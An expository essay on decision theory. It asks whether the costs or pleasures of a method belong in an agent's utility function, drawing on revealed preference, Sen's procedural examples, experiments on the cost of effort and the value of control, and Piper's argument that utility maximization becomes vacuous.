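# Counting the costs of a method in an agent's utility function

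## The argument and the ideas it uses

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit with its values and beliefs. Its main tool is the utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. But people often care about more than the end result. A chess player may refuse to win by cheating, and a commuter may walk to work even though the bus is faster. One way to include such preferences in the theory is to also assign a number to the method a person uses to reach a goal. On that account, the commuter who walks is still choosing the most efficient way to work, because the bus has a cost for her other than travel time.

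A very compact version of this argument comes from a March 2009 discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making, of the post *When It's Not Right to be Rational*. Its author asked whether people sometimes do better by not bringing to mind what they know, and gave the example of someone at the edge of a long drop who had better not look down, because looking sets off a panic that overrides her intentions. Commenters replied that the post conflated two meanings of "rational". An essay on the same site, *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, distinguishes epistemic rationality, which is making one's beliefs more accurate, from instrumental rationality, which is achieving one's values, whatever they are. Not looking down can be instrumentally rational even if it leaves the person less fully aware of where she is.

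One commenter went further and claimed that the only thing we want is to get the things we want in the most efficient way possible. Somebody then asked what method we should use if we want to get those things *without* using the most efficient way. The reply was that efficiency is relative to our values. If we don't want to use the most efficient method, something about it must carry a negative term in our utility function, "just large enough to make another alternative look better", so it wasn't really the most efficient method we had.

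Set out in steps, the reply comes to this:

1. An agent can reach a goal by method A or by method B.
2. Counting only the goal and the resources that each method uses up, A comes out ahead.
3. The agent does not choose A. She chooses B.
4. An agent who does not choose A disvalues something about A, by enough to put B ahead.
5. The efficiency of a method is relative to everything the agent values.
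6. Therefore A was not the most efficient method for this agent.

Step 5 defines how the speaker will use a word. Step 4 is a claim about people, and it is the weak point because it infers what an agent disvalues from what she does not choose. The original comment uses the phrase "methods we don't *want* to use", which makes this inference look easier than it is, since we mostly have to judge what other people want from their choices.

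### Utility, value and efficiency

The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains utility functions through an agent, Jill, who lists her alternatives on lined paper with preferred ones on higher rows. Any numbering that gives higher rows higher numbers is a utility function for Jill. Utility in this sense only marks an alternative's position in her ranking. It isn't pleasure, and Jill doesn't pursue it as a further good alongside health or a faster internet connection.

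A ranking alone can't give meaning to a term being "just large enough", because it doesn't fix the size of the gap between two rows. That requires an interval scale, on which the relative sizes of gaps are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to build one from gambles. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between a sure holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4. You can choose any zero point and unit, and your preferences over lotteries then fix the other numbers.

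The lottery calculation is an instance of expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that action:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Another LessWrong essay, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates this with a woman who has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, and these are also the expected utilities of giving and withholding the drug. The penicillin has only instrumental value, which depends entirely on what the drug leads to and would vanish if it turned out to cause pneumonia. The woman's life has terminal value, meaning that her sibling values it for its own sake. A method normally has only instrumental value. If the utility function includes a term for a method, the agent cares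 about the method itself.

"Efficient" also has two senses here. Technical efficiency means getting the most output from given inputs or, as *Technical and scale efficiency of public community hospitals in Eritrea* also defines it, a given output from the least inputs. In *Can the Illogic of Orthodox Economics Be Overcome By Being Comparative*, Neil Buchanan gives the example of sealing a food can with molten metal. If 3 ml is enough, using 4 ml is technically inefficient. He adds that even this kind of comparison depends on agreeing what the task is. A Prius uses less petrol than a Hummer to move one person, but the Hummer may be more efficient for moving a load of iron. The second sense, efficiency relative to values, extends this dependence to everything the agent cares about. The efficient option is whichever ranks highest when all of it is counted.

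### Ana's loaf

Ana wants a loaf of bread, which is worth 8 to her. Buying it costs her 3 in money and time, and baking it costs her 7. She bakes it, even though the net value is 5 for buying and 1 for baking.

Folding in means describing the outcomes so that they include the method, as "a loaf that Ana bought" and "a loaf that Ana baked", and then giving each method a term of its own. Call these terms m(buy) and m(bake). The totals become 5 + m(buy) and 1 + m(bake), and if baking is to rank at least as high as buying, then

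m(bake) − m(buy) ≥ 4.

If the difference is exactly 4, Ana is indifferent, and if it is larger, she strictly prefers to bake. The LessWrong comment treats the whole difference as a cost of the rejected method. Perhaps Ana dislikes the shop, and m(buy) is −4. But she may just as well enjoy kneading, with m(bake) at +4, or feel a bit of both. Her choice doesn't distinguish these cases. It also doesn't show that the term is "just" large enough, since she would have baked if the difference were 40.

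Folding the costs of a method into the utility function requires rewriting the outcomes to include the method. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a philosopher who holds that people care only about their own states of mind. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, he answers that she did it because she valued that choice above others. The essay replies that this is a type error, because utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility to actions, and he has treated the action's high expected utility as a value placed on an outcome. Someone who says only that Ana "valued baking more" makes the same mistake. Folding in avoids it, but requires the claim that two otherwise identical loaves on the table differ in worth to Ana because of how they got there. Describing outcomes this fully has a precedent in the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow,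 whom *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* quotes as requiring the description to include "everything that matters to the agent".

### From not choosing to disvaluing

According to the theory of revealed preference, which goes back to work by the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938, Ana's baking shows that the method matters to her. An observer infers a revealed preference from someone's choices. If she takes x when she could have had y, she shows that she either prefers x or is indifferent between the two.

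But choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison, though he could in fact have eloped with her. If choice defined preference, Romeo would prefer death to eloping with Juliet, but he didn't know she was alive. Similarly, Ana may not know that the shop has started to sell bread.

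People often don't notice the better method. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, a study in *Nature*, Adams and colleagues gave participants problems they could solve by adding or removing parts. Meyvis and Yoon describe one in which a Lego roof rests on a single corner pillar above a figurine. The task is to make the roof hold a brick, and each added block costs 10 cents. Most people add pillars, but removing the one pillar so that the roof rests on the base is simpler and free. Folding in would mean attributing to these people a distaste for removing blocks. But across eight experiments, participants were more likely to find the better subtractive change when the task cued them to consider subtraction. Such a cue seems more likely to help someone who had overlooked an option than someone who disliked it.

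Habit can also keep people from using a simpler solution. In the water-jar experiments that began with Luchins, people learn a routine for measuring out a quantity of water and then, as *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* reports, keep using it on problems that have a much simpler solution. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* reports that many of them then declare a new problem insoluble, though a control group without the training solves it easily. It would be odd to say that they disvalue a solution they believe doesn't exist.

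Some people know the better option, want it more, and still don't take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a man whose strongest desire is for health but who intends to smoke out of habit. The post that started the LessWrong exchange describes a person who freezes above a drop, which doesn't show that she prefers to stay there. Similarly, Ana may have resolved to buy a loaf and spend the afternoon on her tax return, but be baking because she can't face the tax return. (A determined defender could add a term for that dread to her utility function.) So step 4 holds only for an agent who knows her options, has considered them and acts on her judgment, and we can't tell from Ana's baking alone whether she is such an agent.

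### A definition, a representation, a piece of advice

How much this weakens the argument depends on the argument's purpose. One can read it as a definition of "efficient", as a claim that a utility function can represent any choice, or as advice about how to decide, and it is easy to shift between these readings.

The commenter's qualification, "at least the way I'm using the term", suggests that the claim is a definition. If "efficient" just means "ranked highest by everything the agent values", an agent who prefers baking on the whole has found the efficient method, and no fact about ovens or prices could show otherwise. That is acceptable as a stipulation, but we learn very little from it. Buchanan jokingly advised an audience to call everything they liked efficient and everything they disliked inefficient, because they would always be right (and always wrong). The same LessWrong discussion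 includes a similar dispute about "rational". One commenter said it was never right to be irrational and offered to show that any counterexample was an irrational decision. Another answered that either "right" and "rational" meant the same thing or the belief was unfalsifiable. The objection that the argument is vacuous, in the sense that no possible behaviour could contradict it, therefore applies most strongly to the definition. The economists' dispute over waste in firms also applies most strongly there, because a manager who likes an easy life can hardly waste anything if the easy life counts as one of the products.

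The representation claim is mathematical, and it is true when stated carefully. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem, for a finite set of options, some ordinal utility function represents an agent's preferences exactly when they are complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if she ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, then she ranks C at least as high as A). Ana's preference for baking easily meets both conditions. But the theorem reveals nothing new about Ana. Arbital's *Utility function* points out that the same behaviour is consistent with more than one utility function, and that an agent may not represent any utility function to itself. The philosophers Meacham and Weisberg argue more generally that representation theorems can't explain what utilities are or justify the rule that people should maximize expected utility. Mistakes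 are a problem for anyone who treats the representing numbers as a measure of what Ana cares about. The representation claim also faces the question of how finely one may describe outcomes, since with fine enough descriptions even circular preferences stop looking circular. Another difficulty is that expected utility theory separates acts from outcomes, and has to cope with outcomes that now contain the act.

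Read as advice, the argument is that people should count what they have against a method before they call it the most efficient. This reading is the most useful in practice, partly because a person can fail to follow the advice. It also helps to explain why efficiency is unpopular. A parent who complains that a childcare centre cares only about efficiency usually means that it packs children into a room to save money. Strictly, the fault lies in the centre's goal, since it is efficient at making a profit within the law, and the parent wouldn't complain about a centre that served the parent's own values as efficiently. But efficiency partly deserves its bad name. Someone who sets out to run an efficient centre rarely knows exactly what makes a centre good, and can put even less of it into numbers, so she tends to leave out whatever she can't count, such as how the staff go about their day.

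The advice has difficulties. Counting takes time and effort, which are costs too, and some objections to a method don't work like costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two cases. In one, somebody ought to take a job in Alaska and could fly there, but the flight costs more than the job would pay. It's natural to say that he has some reason to fly but that the expense outweighs it. In the other, somebody has reason to improve college policy, and the only way is to kill the old don who blocks every change. Some philosophers would deny that he has any reason to kill the don. A large negative term for the method doesn't capture that denial, because the better policy would still count as a reason for the killing, though an outweighed one.

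## How a method enters the utility function, and how its weight is measured

To write folding in as a formula, call an end x and its value v(x), so that v(loaf) = 8 for Ana. Then replace the end by a pair (x, m), where m is the method that led to it. A utility function over pairs could give (loaf, buy) and (loaf, bake) any numbers at all. The simplest version that gives the method a separate price is

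u(x, m) = v(x) − c(m),

where c(m) is everything that counts against the method, less anything that counts in its favour.

Part of c(m) is the resources that the method uses up, such as money, flour and time. Call their value r(m). For Ana, r(buy) = 3 and r(bake) = 7. She may also dislike the method itself, by an amount d(m), or like it, by an amount l(m), and many people do both at once with things like running. So

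c(m) = r(m) + d(m) − l(m).

The resources have only instrumental value, whereas Ana likes or dislikes the method itself. Her method term is therefore t(m) = l(m) − d(m), which can be positive or negative. If somebody gave Ana back all the money and time she spent on the loaf, r(m) would drop out, and any preference she still had between buying and baking would come from t(m). Effort can count in either r(m) or d(m). Kneading uses up a resource if it leaves Ana too tired to do her tax return, but if it is only tedious while it lasts, it belongs in d(m).

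An observer can easily count the resources twice. Suppose someone asks Ana what each loaf is worth to her, all told, and she answers 5 for the bought one and 1 for the baked one. She has already subtracted the money and time. If the observer treats her answers as v and subtracts r(m) again, the results are 2 and −6. The gap between the methods has grown from 4 to 8, so when Ana bakes, the observer concludes that her method terms differ by at least 8, which is twice what her behaviour supports. The mistake is harder to spot when x describes Ana's whole situation at the end of the day, including the money she has left. In that case v(x) already includes the price of bread, and r(m) should contain only what x leaves out. Dislike can also overlap with resources. If Ana says she hates baking because it takes all afternoon, she is partly describing the time already counted in r(bake), so d(bake)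 should include only what she would still mind if she got the afternoon back.

### When the two parts can be added

The additive formula is a real restriction on what someone can prefer. Take two methods, m₁ and m₂, and subtract:

u(x, m₁) − u(x, m₂) = c(m₂) − c(m₁).

The end x no longer appears, so the ranking of the methods must not depend on the end. By the same reasoning, the ranking of the ends must not depend on the method. If utilities are on an interval scale, the utility difference between two methods must also be the same for every end.

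Consider a hiker who can travel on foot or by helicopter. She wants to walk up to the summit and would get little from being flown there. Later she breaks an ankle and wants to reach a hospital, and now she very much prefers the helicopter. Suppose her utilities are these:

| | On foot | By helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Summit | 10 | 2 |
| Hospital | 1 | 8 |

No single value of c(helicopter) fits both rows, because the helicopter would have to cost her 8 more than walking to fit the first row and 7 less to fit the second.

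Two coin tosses show the same failure. In the first, heads means she walks to the summit and tails means she flies to the hospital. In the second, heads means she flies to the summit and tails means she walks to the hospital. Both tosses give her the same chance of each end and the same chance of each method, so the additive formula gives them equal expected utility. By her actual numbers, the first is worth 9 and the second 1.5. Anyone who prefers one such toss to the other has preferences that the additive formula can't represent.

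One response is to let the cost depend on the end, as c(m, x). This always works, because each pair of method and end can have its own number. But then we can't measure the cost of walking on one trip and apply it to another. It may be better to describe the goal differently. Perhaps the hiker wants to have climbed the mountain, in which case walking is part of her goal and the helicopter doesn't achieve it. For Ana, the additive form is probably good enough, provided she'd enjoy kneading about as much if she were making rolls.

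### Sen's garden chair

The economist Amartya Sen gave this subject much of its vocabulary. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen calls the end result alone, x, a culmination outcome. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process that led to x, including who did the choosing. In his example, a guest arrives at a garden party and sees at once which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if the host steered her to it, but if the host leaves the choice to her, she takes another chair.

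This guest's preferences are consistent, because being given the best chair by the host and dashing for it herself are different comprehensive outcomes with the same culmination outcome. But her preferences don't fit the additive formula if the only methods are "chosen by me" and "chosen by the host". Suppose the best chair is worth 10 to her if the host assigns it and 5 if she takes it herself, while a plain chair is worth 6 either way. She then prefers the best chair when the host chooses and the plain one when she chooses. To restore additivity, we would have to describe the method more narrowly, as "taking the best chair for oneself", and that description already refers to the end and the other free chairs.

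Sen offers four explanations of why the act of choosing might matter to her:

- She may want a reputation for generosity, and expect to profit from it later.
- She may think it morally wrong to grab the best chair and deprive the others of it.
- Her own well-being may suffer directly, because she doesn't enjoy the looks she gets on her way to the chair.
- She may simply be following a rule of proper behaviour, without any conscious ethics and without expecting anything from it.

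These don't all belong in the same part of the utility function. Reputation is a later consequence, so if x covers next month's invitations as well as this afternoon's seating, v(x) already includes it, and another term in c(m) would count it twice. The discomfort of the looks is clearly a negative method term. The moral and rule-following guests are harder to place. We can find a number large enough to outweigh the comfort of the chair, but it isn't obvious that either guest weighs anything against that comfort. Sen thinks an appropriately formulated theory of maximizing can accommodate preferences about the process, but only after significant changes to the regularities that standard models assume in people's choices.

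All four guests end up in the plain chair, so someone watching the party couldn't tell them apart or know how much any of them would mind taking the best one.

### What a choice reveals about size

In this notation, Ana's decision to bake gives only the lower bound

t(bake) − t(buy) ≥ 7 − 3 = 4.

To find an upper bound, we have to make baking more expensive until she gives it up. Suppose that flour and fuel become dearer, baking now costs her 9, and she switches to buying. Then

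t(bake) − t(buy) ≤ 9 − 3 = 6,

and the difference lies between 4 and 6. Trying a cost of 8 would halve the interval, and after five such trials it would be only 1/16 wide.

This works only if the method terms stay the same while the costs change. But Ana may resent the new price of flour so much that it spoils baking for her, which would change t(bake) as well as r(bake). It also works only if she notices the prices and chooses each time as she would if nobody were studying her.

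Even a narrow interval locates only the difference between the two terms, so we can't learn from more price changes whether she likes kneading or dislikes the shop. A third option might help. Suppose a neighbour offers to bring her a loaf, also at a cost of 3, and she has no feelings about this method, so its term is 0. If she still bakes, t(bake) is at least 4, and her liking for baking is enough to explain her choice. If she accepts the offer, t(bake) is at most 4, so t(buy) is at most 0, and she dislikes the shop unless t(buy) is exactly 0.

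### The price of mental effort

The psychologists Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) used the same halving procedure to put a price on mental effort in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort*. Participants first practised the N-back, a memory task in which letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each matches the letter N places earlier. This is easy when N is 1 and much harder when N is 4. Participants then chose repeatedly between redoing the 1-back for a smaller sum and redoing a harder level for $2. The smaller offer started at $1, rose whenever a participant picked the harder task and fell whenever she picked the easier one. Each adjustment was half the size of the last, and the sixth was about 1.5 cents. At the end, participants repeated one of the tasks they had chosen, for the money offered.

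The 25 younger adults, aged 18 to 30, were on average as happy to do the 1-back for $0.98 as the 4-back for $2. They in effect gave up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. The 25 older adults, aged 63 to 88, gave up $1.60.

Time can't explain this, since every level took equally long. Fear of losing the payment shouldn't explain it, because the experimenters told participants that payment depended on keeping up their effort, not on their score. People may also dislike doing badly, and they did do worse at the harder levels, so Westbrook and colleagues controlled statistically for accuracy and response time. The harder levels still lowered the value of the offers. They also compared older adults on the 3-back with younger adults on the 4-back, where the two groups were about equally accurate, and the older adults still put a lower value on the offer.

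This doesn't fully rule out the dislike of failing, because someone may feel that she is failing even when she is as accurate as her neighbour. In a second experiment, with 33 new participants, those who said that their choices depended on whether they could get a high score also tended to demand more for the hard task. Once the researchers took this into account, the difference between the age groups was only a trend (p = 0.059). At least some of what the experiment measures as effort may therefore be the unpleasantness of a poor score.

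The procedure also couldn't detect whether anyone liked effort, because it never offered a harder task for less money. Westbrook and colleagues point out that some people may find the 1-back boring and prefer the 2-back even for lower pay. Some participants chose the harder levels every time, so the experiment gave only a bound for them, as Ana's first decision to bake did.

The price is also in dollars, and a dollar may not be worth the same to everybody. A retired person who cares little about an extra dollar will give it up to avoid even a mild annoyance. The researchers found that income didn't explain the age difference in effort costs, though it did explain one in how much people discounted delayed rewards. They concede that they still can't rule out a difference in how much the money was worth to each age group. *Increased Cognitive Effort Costs in Healthy Aging and Preclinical Alzheimer's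 Disease* reports that older adults' effort costs on a working-memory task correlated highly with their effort costs in understanding speech, but not with their working-memory capacity. This is some evidence that the researchers were measuring a fairly general trait, and that a high price for effort doesn't seem to be just a result of low ability.

The second experiment also bears on the additive formula. Participants were offered either $5 or $1 to do the 3-back. The task took $1.93 off the value of the $5 offer and $0.40 off the $1 offer, close to 40 per cent each time, whereas a fixed cost in money would have taken the same amount off both. The ranking of the tasks didn't change with the reward, so the weaker condition for additivity held, but the gap between them grew as the reward increased.

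The simpler reading is that effort here discounts the reward, rather than subtracting a constant amount of utility. The formula could still hold if the utility of money rises with its logarithm, because multiplying by 0.6 is the same as subtracting a constant from the logarithm. But each extra dollar would then have to matter much less to people at $5 than at $1, which is hard to believe of adults who have other money. If effort does discount the reward, an experimenter who measures how many dollars it takes off a $2 reward shouldn't expect to find the same amount with $200.

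### The price of control

Most people in the N-back experiment paid to avoid a method, whereas experiments on control test whether people will pay to use one. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), each participant was about to take a ten-question logic quiz, and so was an anonymous partner. She saw each question on both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that the person taking that quiz would answer it correctly, under a payment rule meant to reward honest estimates. She learned only afterward that she would make ten choices between two bets. One bet paid $20 if she correctly answered a particular question on her own quiz, and the other paid $20 if her partner correctly answered a particular question on his. When choosing, she saw her two estimates but not the questions.

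People who wanted only money and judged everyone accurately would bet on themselves half the time. The participants did so in 59.9 per cent of the 813 choices. They were too optimistic about themselves, and would have bet on themselves in 56.3 per cent of choices if they had followed their own estimates. Overconfidence therefore explains about two thirds of the excess over a half, and Owens and colleagues attribute the rest to a preference for controlling one's own payoff. This preference had the largest effect when acting on it meant giving up little expected money. When participants' estimates for themselves and the other person were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 53.8 per cent that their estimates would predict. The 2014 journal version of *The Control Premium* reports a wider overall gap, with an actual rate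 of 64.9 per cent and a predicted rate of 56.4 per cent.

The average participant gave up between $0.62 and $1.19 for control, or 8 to 15 per cent of what she could expect to earn from a bet. The range is wide because participants' choices, like Ana's, only put bounds on the premium. Suppose a participant bets on her partner when his chance is 20 points better than hers, and on herself when the chances are equal. She switches somewhere between 0 and 20 points, but her choices don't show where. Owens and colleagues got the higher average by taking the midpoint, which implies that she'd give up 10 points, or $2, for control. They got the lower one by assigning a premium of zero to everyone who never took the worse bet. 45 of 68 people valued control by the midpoint rule, but only 18 of 69 did by the stricter one. A few people seemed to prefer giving control away.

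The design rules out several explanations other than a method term. The estimates already account for beliefs about who will answer correctly. Attitudes to risk don't matter, because both bets pay either $20 or nothing, so anyone who cares only about money will take the one more likely to pay.

Ambiguity is harder to deal with, because a participant knows her own mind better than her partner's and might bet on herself merely to avoid a chance she can't judge well. So in one version of the experiment she also saw her partner's estimate of his own chances. In another she saw this estimate, his score on an earlier quiz and how often previous participants had answered the question correctly. The pooled results suggest that the fullest information removed the effect. People bet on themselves 4.4 points more often than their estimates implied in the basic version, 5.8 points more often with some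 information, and 0.4 points more often with the most. But the average cutoffs of individual participants rose with each addition, from 4.1 to 6.9 to 7.7 points.

Owens and colleagues trust the individual figures more than the pooled one, because a few people in the most informative version lowered the pooled figure by repeatedly betting on their partners against their own estimates. That is reasonable up to a point, but they could calculate a cutoff only for people whose choices fitted one. This excluded some of the people who had lowered the pooled figure, and left only 20 to 28 people with a usable cutoff in each version. The experiment is fair evidence that people will pay for control, but weaker evidence that this has nothing to do with ambiguity.

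The estimate may also be too low. The payment rule for the probability estimates sometimes replaced a bet on the participant's own answer with a random lottery. A participant who likes control could overstate her chances to keep the bet on herself, and the researchers would then count some of her taste for control as overconfidence.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, took a different approach that did not ask participants to state probabilities. A participant in the role of principal could either choose a project and how much costly effort to put into it, or let an agent make both decisions. She named the lowest level of effort by the agent at which she would delegate. Her answer implies that at that level she is indifferent between deciding and delegating. Each option amounts to a lottery over money for her and the agent, and in a later part of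 the experiment she put a price on both lotteries, with no decision attached to either. If she cared only about the payoffs, the prices would be the same. On average, participants priced the lottery from delegating about 17 per cent higher, which means they had required a better lottery as compensation for giving up the decision.

This comparison controls for attitudes to risk, since the participant prices the same gambles she faced before, and for generosity or spite towards the agent, since the lotteries include his payoff. She also doesn't need to guess how hard he will work, because she hands over the decision only if he works hard enough. But the comparison doesn't fully exclude a habit from ordinary bargaining. People are used to asking for more than they would accept, and a principal who did so here would seem to value the decision for its own sake.

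Even if Bartling and colleagues have found a real method term, their result doesn't identify the motive behind it. A principal might dislike being subject to someone else's decision, enjoy deciding for the agent, or want to carry out her own decision. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports an extension of the experiment in France and Japan that separated these motives. Participants in both countries valued control, and the wish to carry out one's own decision was the only significant motive in either. This affects how we should describe m, because a principal with that wish would find a roll of a die no better than the agent's decision, whereas one who mainly disliked being subject to other people's decisions shouldn't mind the die.

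*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* explains this whole group of experiments in a similar way, by proposing that people want to be an author of the result. It cites Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people are unwilling to use algorithms that predict far better than they do unless they can have some small effect on the prediction. Someone who wanted full control would hardly be satisfied with a small adjustment. The size of the term also varies between people. Freundt and Herz developed another way to separate the intrinsic value of choosing for oneself from its practical benefits, and found in a large online sample that people have such a preference but differ substantially in its strength. An average premium of 8 or 17 per cent may therefore describe few of the people it came from.

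### Procedural utility

Economists also study method terms under the name "procedural utility". *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) argues that people value procedures as well as outcomes, and that economics should take this into account much more widely. *Beyond outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2005) divides procedural utility by source. People can get it from institutions, meaning the way a society or an organisation makes decisions, from activities they like or dislike in themselves, and from how others treat them. Ana's kneading is an activity in this sense, while the chair the host offers is closer to treatment. *The Relevance of Procedural Utility for Economics* (Benz) also distinguishes procedural utility from a concern for fair outcomes or for other people's intentions. An employee may think that her pay is fair and that her manager means well, and still object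 that nobody consulted her.

"Utility" has a different meaning in this literature, where it usually refers to well-being, which researchers measure by asking people how satisfied they are. Well-being can differ from preference. For example, a person may insist on voting out of duty and get no satisfaction from it.

Frey and Stutzer tested for procedural utility without observing any choices. Swiss cantons differ in how much say they give citizens in political decisions, and foreign residents can't vote but live under the same policies. If political rights lead to better policies, both groups should benefit, but citizens should benefit more if taking part is also worth something in itself. Frey and Stutzer found that both groups reported greater satisfaction with life in cantons with more extensive rights, and that the difference was larger for citizens.

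The comparison removes the effect of benefits that citizens and foreigners share, such as competent administration. But voters may choose policies that suit themselves, in which case the citizens' extra satisfaction would come partly from outcomes. The laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter fixes what each person can win. But they use bets of about $20 and a few minutes of memory tasks, and we've seen that the price of effort changed even between $1 and $5.

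## Whether the claim becomes empty

The experiments on effort and control measured a method term by offering people the same method at several prices. The LessWrong commenter started from a single choice and added whatever term would make it rank highest. Anyone can do this for any choice, so perhaps no behaviour could contradict the claim that people choose what is most efficient relative to their values.

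In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper argues that the principle "If a rational agent acts, she maximizes utility" becomes either vacuous or inconsistent when applied to all human action. She objects only to this unlimited scope, and allows that the utility-maximizing model may work well for investments, insurance or lottery tickets.

### Efficiency as an aim and as a standard

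Piper points out that even someone with a single end and plenty of resources has reason to be technically efficient, because he may later need what he wastes now. The glassmaker Waterford Crystal seems to reject efficiency when it announces that it takes 1,120 times longer than necessary to make a glass, which is 14 hours compared with 45 seconds for a machine. Piper isn't persuaded that the company has given up efficiency. If its customers are paying for handwork, a machine can't make the product they want.

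Efficiency is also only one way of acting. Ana can get her loaf efficiently, honestly or tastefully. Piper calls an ordinary goal, such as getting the loaf, an "object-end", and uses "meta-end" for an aim about how to reach that goal. Efficiency is then a meta-end that a person may or may not adopt.

Piper gives the example of Myrtle, who wants to live simply, which may require her to weave her own cloth, chop firewood and collect rainwater. Myrtle also likes to get things done efficiently, so she has to decide how much time and energy to give up for simplicity. She does this by comparing the costs and benefits of being efficient, which sounds like asking whether efficiency is efficient. Piper resolves this apparent paradox by using "efficiency" only for the aim that competes with simplicity, and "utility-maximization" for the standard by which Myrtle orders all her aims. Piper calls the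 ordered collection of aims a coherence set.

In the LessWrong exchange, the questioner treated efficiency as an aim that one might reject, but the commenter treated it as the standard that ranks all our aims, which nobody can reject simply by preferring something else.

### The inefficient bureaucrat

A defender of efficiency may say that words like "most" and "successfully" apply to every aim. Myrtle can live simply to a greater or lesser degree, so perhaps she is just trying to be efficient at simplicity. Piper replies with the story of Reginald, a mole in a local government office, assigned to obstruct its work as fully as possible. He deliberately pursues its official aims inefficiently by flooding himself and his staff with useless paperwork.

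Reginald can obstruct efficiently. He could print the forms himself and hope that his staff use them, but convincing his superiors that the forms are useful works better. He could try to convince them with a few tactless remarks about their record-keeping, but arguing eloquently works better. He chooses the better option both times. To be eloquent, he should rehearse, but rehearsing bores him. He decides to rely on his wits, knowing that he will probably forget some of his arguments and deliver the rest with less polish.

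Reginald now seems to have put excitement ahead of efficiency. In Piper's story, an efficiency expert denies this and says that Reginald has efficiently achieved the aim of avoiding boredom by relying on his wits. Piper then asks by what means Reginald efficiently achieves the aim of relying on his wits. The expert can only answer that he does it by relying on his wits.

Rehearsing causes eloquence, and some ways of rehearsing produce more of it than others, so we can ask which is the most efficient. But relying on one's wits doesn't cause itself. The expert has described the same act twice, first as the means and then as the end. Every act is a perfect means to itself in this sense, so anyone who acts intentionally acts efficiently, and the claim becomes empty. Some economists accept this. Piper quotes D. M. Winch, who wrote that consumers maximize utility, defined utility as whatever they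 try to maximize, and added that this truism "is completely general and cannot be false".

Folding the method into the end runs the same risk. If Ana's end is "a loaf that I baked", buying a loaf can't achieve it at all, so baking wins because it has no competitor. The method term avoids part of Piper's objection because it has a size, so a high enough price of flour can outweigh Ana's liking for baking. But this gives the claim content only if we can determine the size without relying on the choice we want to explain.

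### Can anyone fail to maximize?

A defender might appeal to the standard that orders all of someone's ends instead of considering single acts. People do seem to fall short of this standard. Myrtle may find that she can't combine a simple life, efficiency and a full-time job. In another of Piper's examples, a gambling addict subordinates everything else to winning the lottery, and so loses the resources she needs for any of her ends.

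But suppose someone has put her ends in order and then pursues one that conflicts with that order. Piper thinks the utility theorist should call this irrational, but the theorist defined irrationality as failing to order one's ends, and this person did order hers. She need not have left the conflicting end out by mistake, since people can pursue ends that aren't their own. Society traditionally expected wives to pursue their husbands' ends, and some did so despite serious reservations.

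If the end is her own, a defender can say that she has changed her mind. Her behaviour is evidence that she has reordered her ends and now puts this one first, and a revealed preference theorist would treat it as conclusive. She is then still maximizing utility, but so is everyone else, because any deviation would count as a reordering. A defender could instead deny that the deviation was a genuine action. As Piper points out, the standard is still vacuous if behaviour that breaks it doesn't count as action.

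Piper makes a similar complaint about the economist Herbert Simon's suggestion that people look for an option that is good enough. Piper quotes his remark that when people fail to find a satisfactory option, they lower their standard, which tends to guarantee that one exists. Appealing to unconscious desires doesn't help either. If somebody keeps making herself miserable, a theorist can say that her misery serves an unconscious end, and Piper observes that her conscious actions then become efficient means to it.

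Piper presses the point with Sylvester, who has to choose between dentistry and poetry. He decides that he'd be happier overall as a rich dentist, but then finds himself writing poems, attending readings, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his practice. He regrets the cavities he won't fill and the cruises he won't take. His writing is clearly action, and Piper thinks we can't say that he has reordered his ends if he recognises that he is sacrificing his happiness. Her explanation is that an end can rank low and still be compelling enough to act on. Someone may reply that poetry must rank higher if it moves Sylvester to act, but Piper says this assumes what is in dispute.

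How damaging this is depends on what "utility" means. If it means happiness, Sylvester is a counterexample, and the principle is false rather than vacuous. If the utility numbers only record what Sylvester chooses, poetry has the higher number by definition, and his regrets are irrelevant. Piper deliberately uses a loose notion of utility and argues that the problem arises on every interpretation. But the example works because we know Sylvester's considered judgment and his regret as well as his behaviour. If our theory includes such evidence, we can say that he acted against his ranking, and then not all behaviour fits the ranking.

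A defender may accept this and still insist that everyone ought to maximize utility. Piper replies that maximizing then becomes an absolute end, one that nobody may give up for the sake of another. It would need a justification, but the only one available within the theory is that maximizing utility maximizes utility, so she concludes that the end is rationally arbitrary. This is a problem for the argument as advice, but much less so for someone who uses a utility function only to describe behaviour from outside, which Piper allows.

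### A utility function for any behaviour

It is possible to prove that some utility function fits any behaviour whatsoever. Call everything that happens to an agent, together with everything it does, a history. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning a rule that gives the one action it takes after each possible course of events so far. Now define a utility function over complete histories:

U(h) = 1 if the agent acts as π prescribes at every point in h

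U(h) = 0 otherwise

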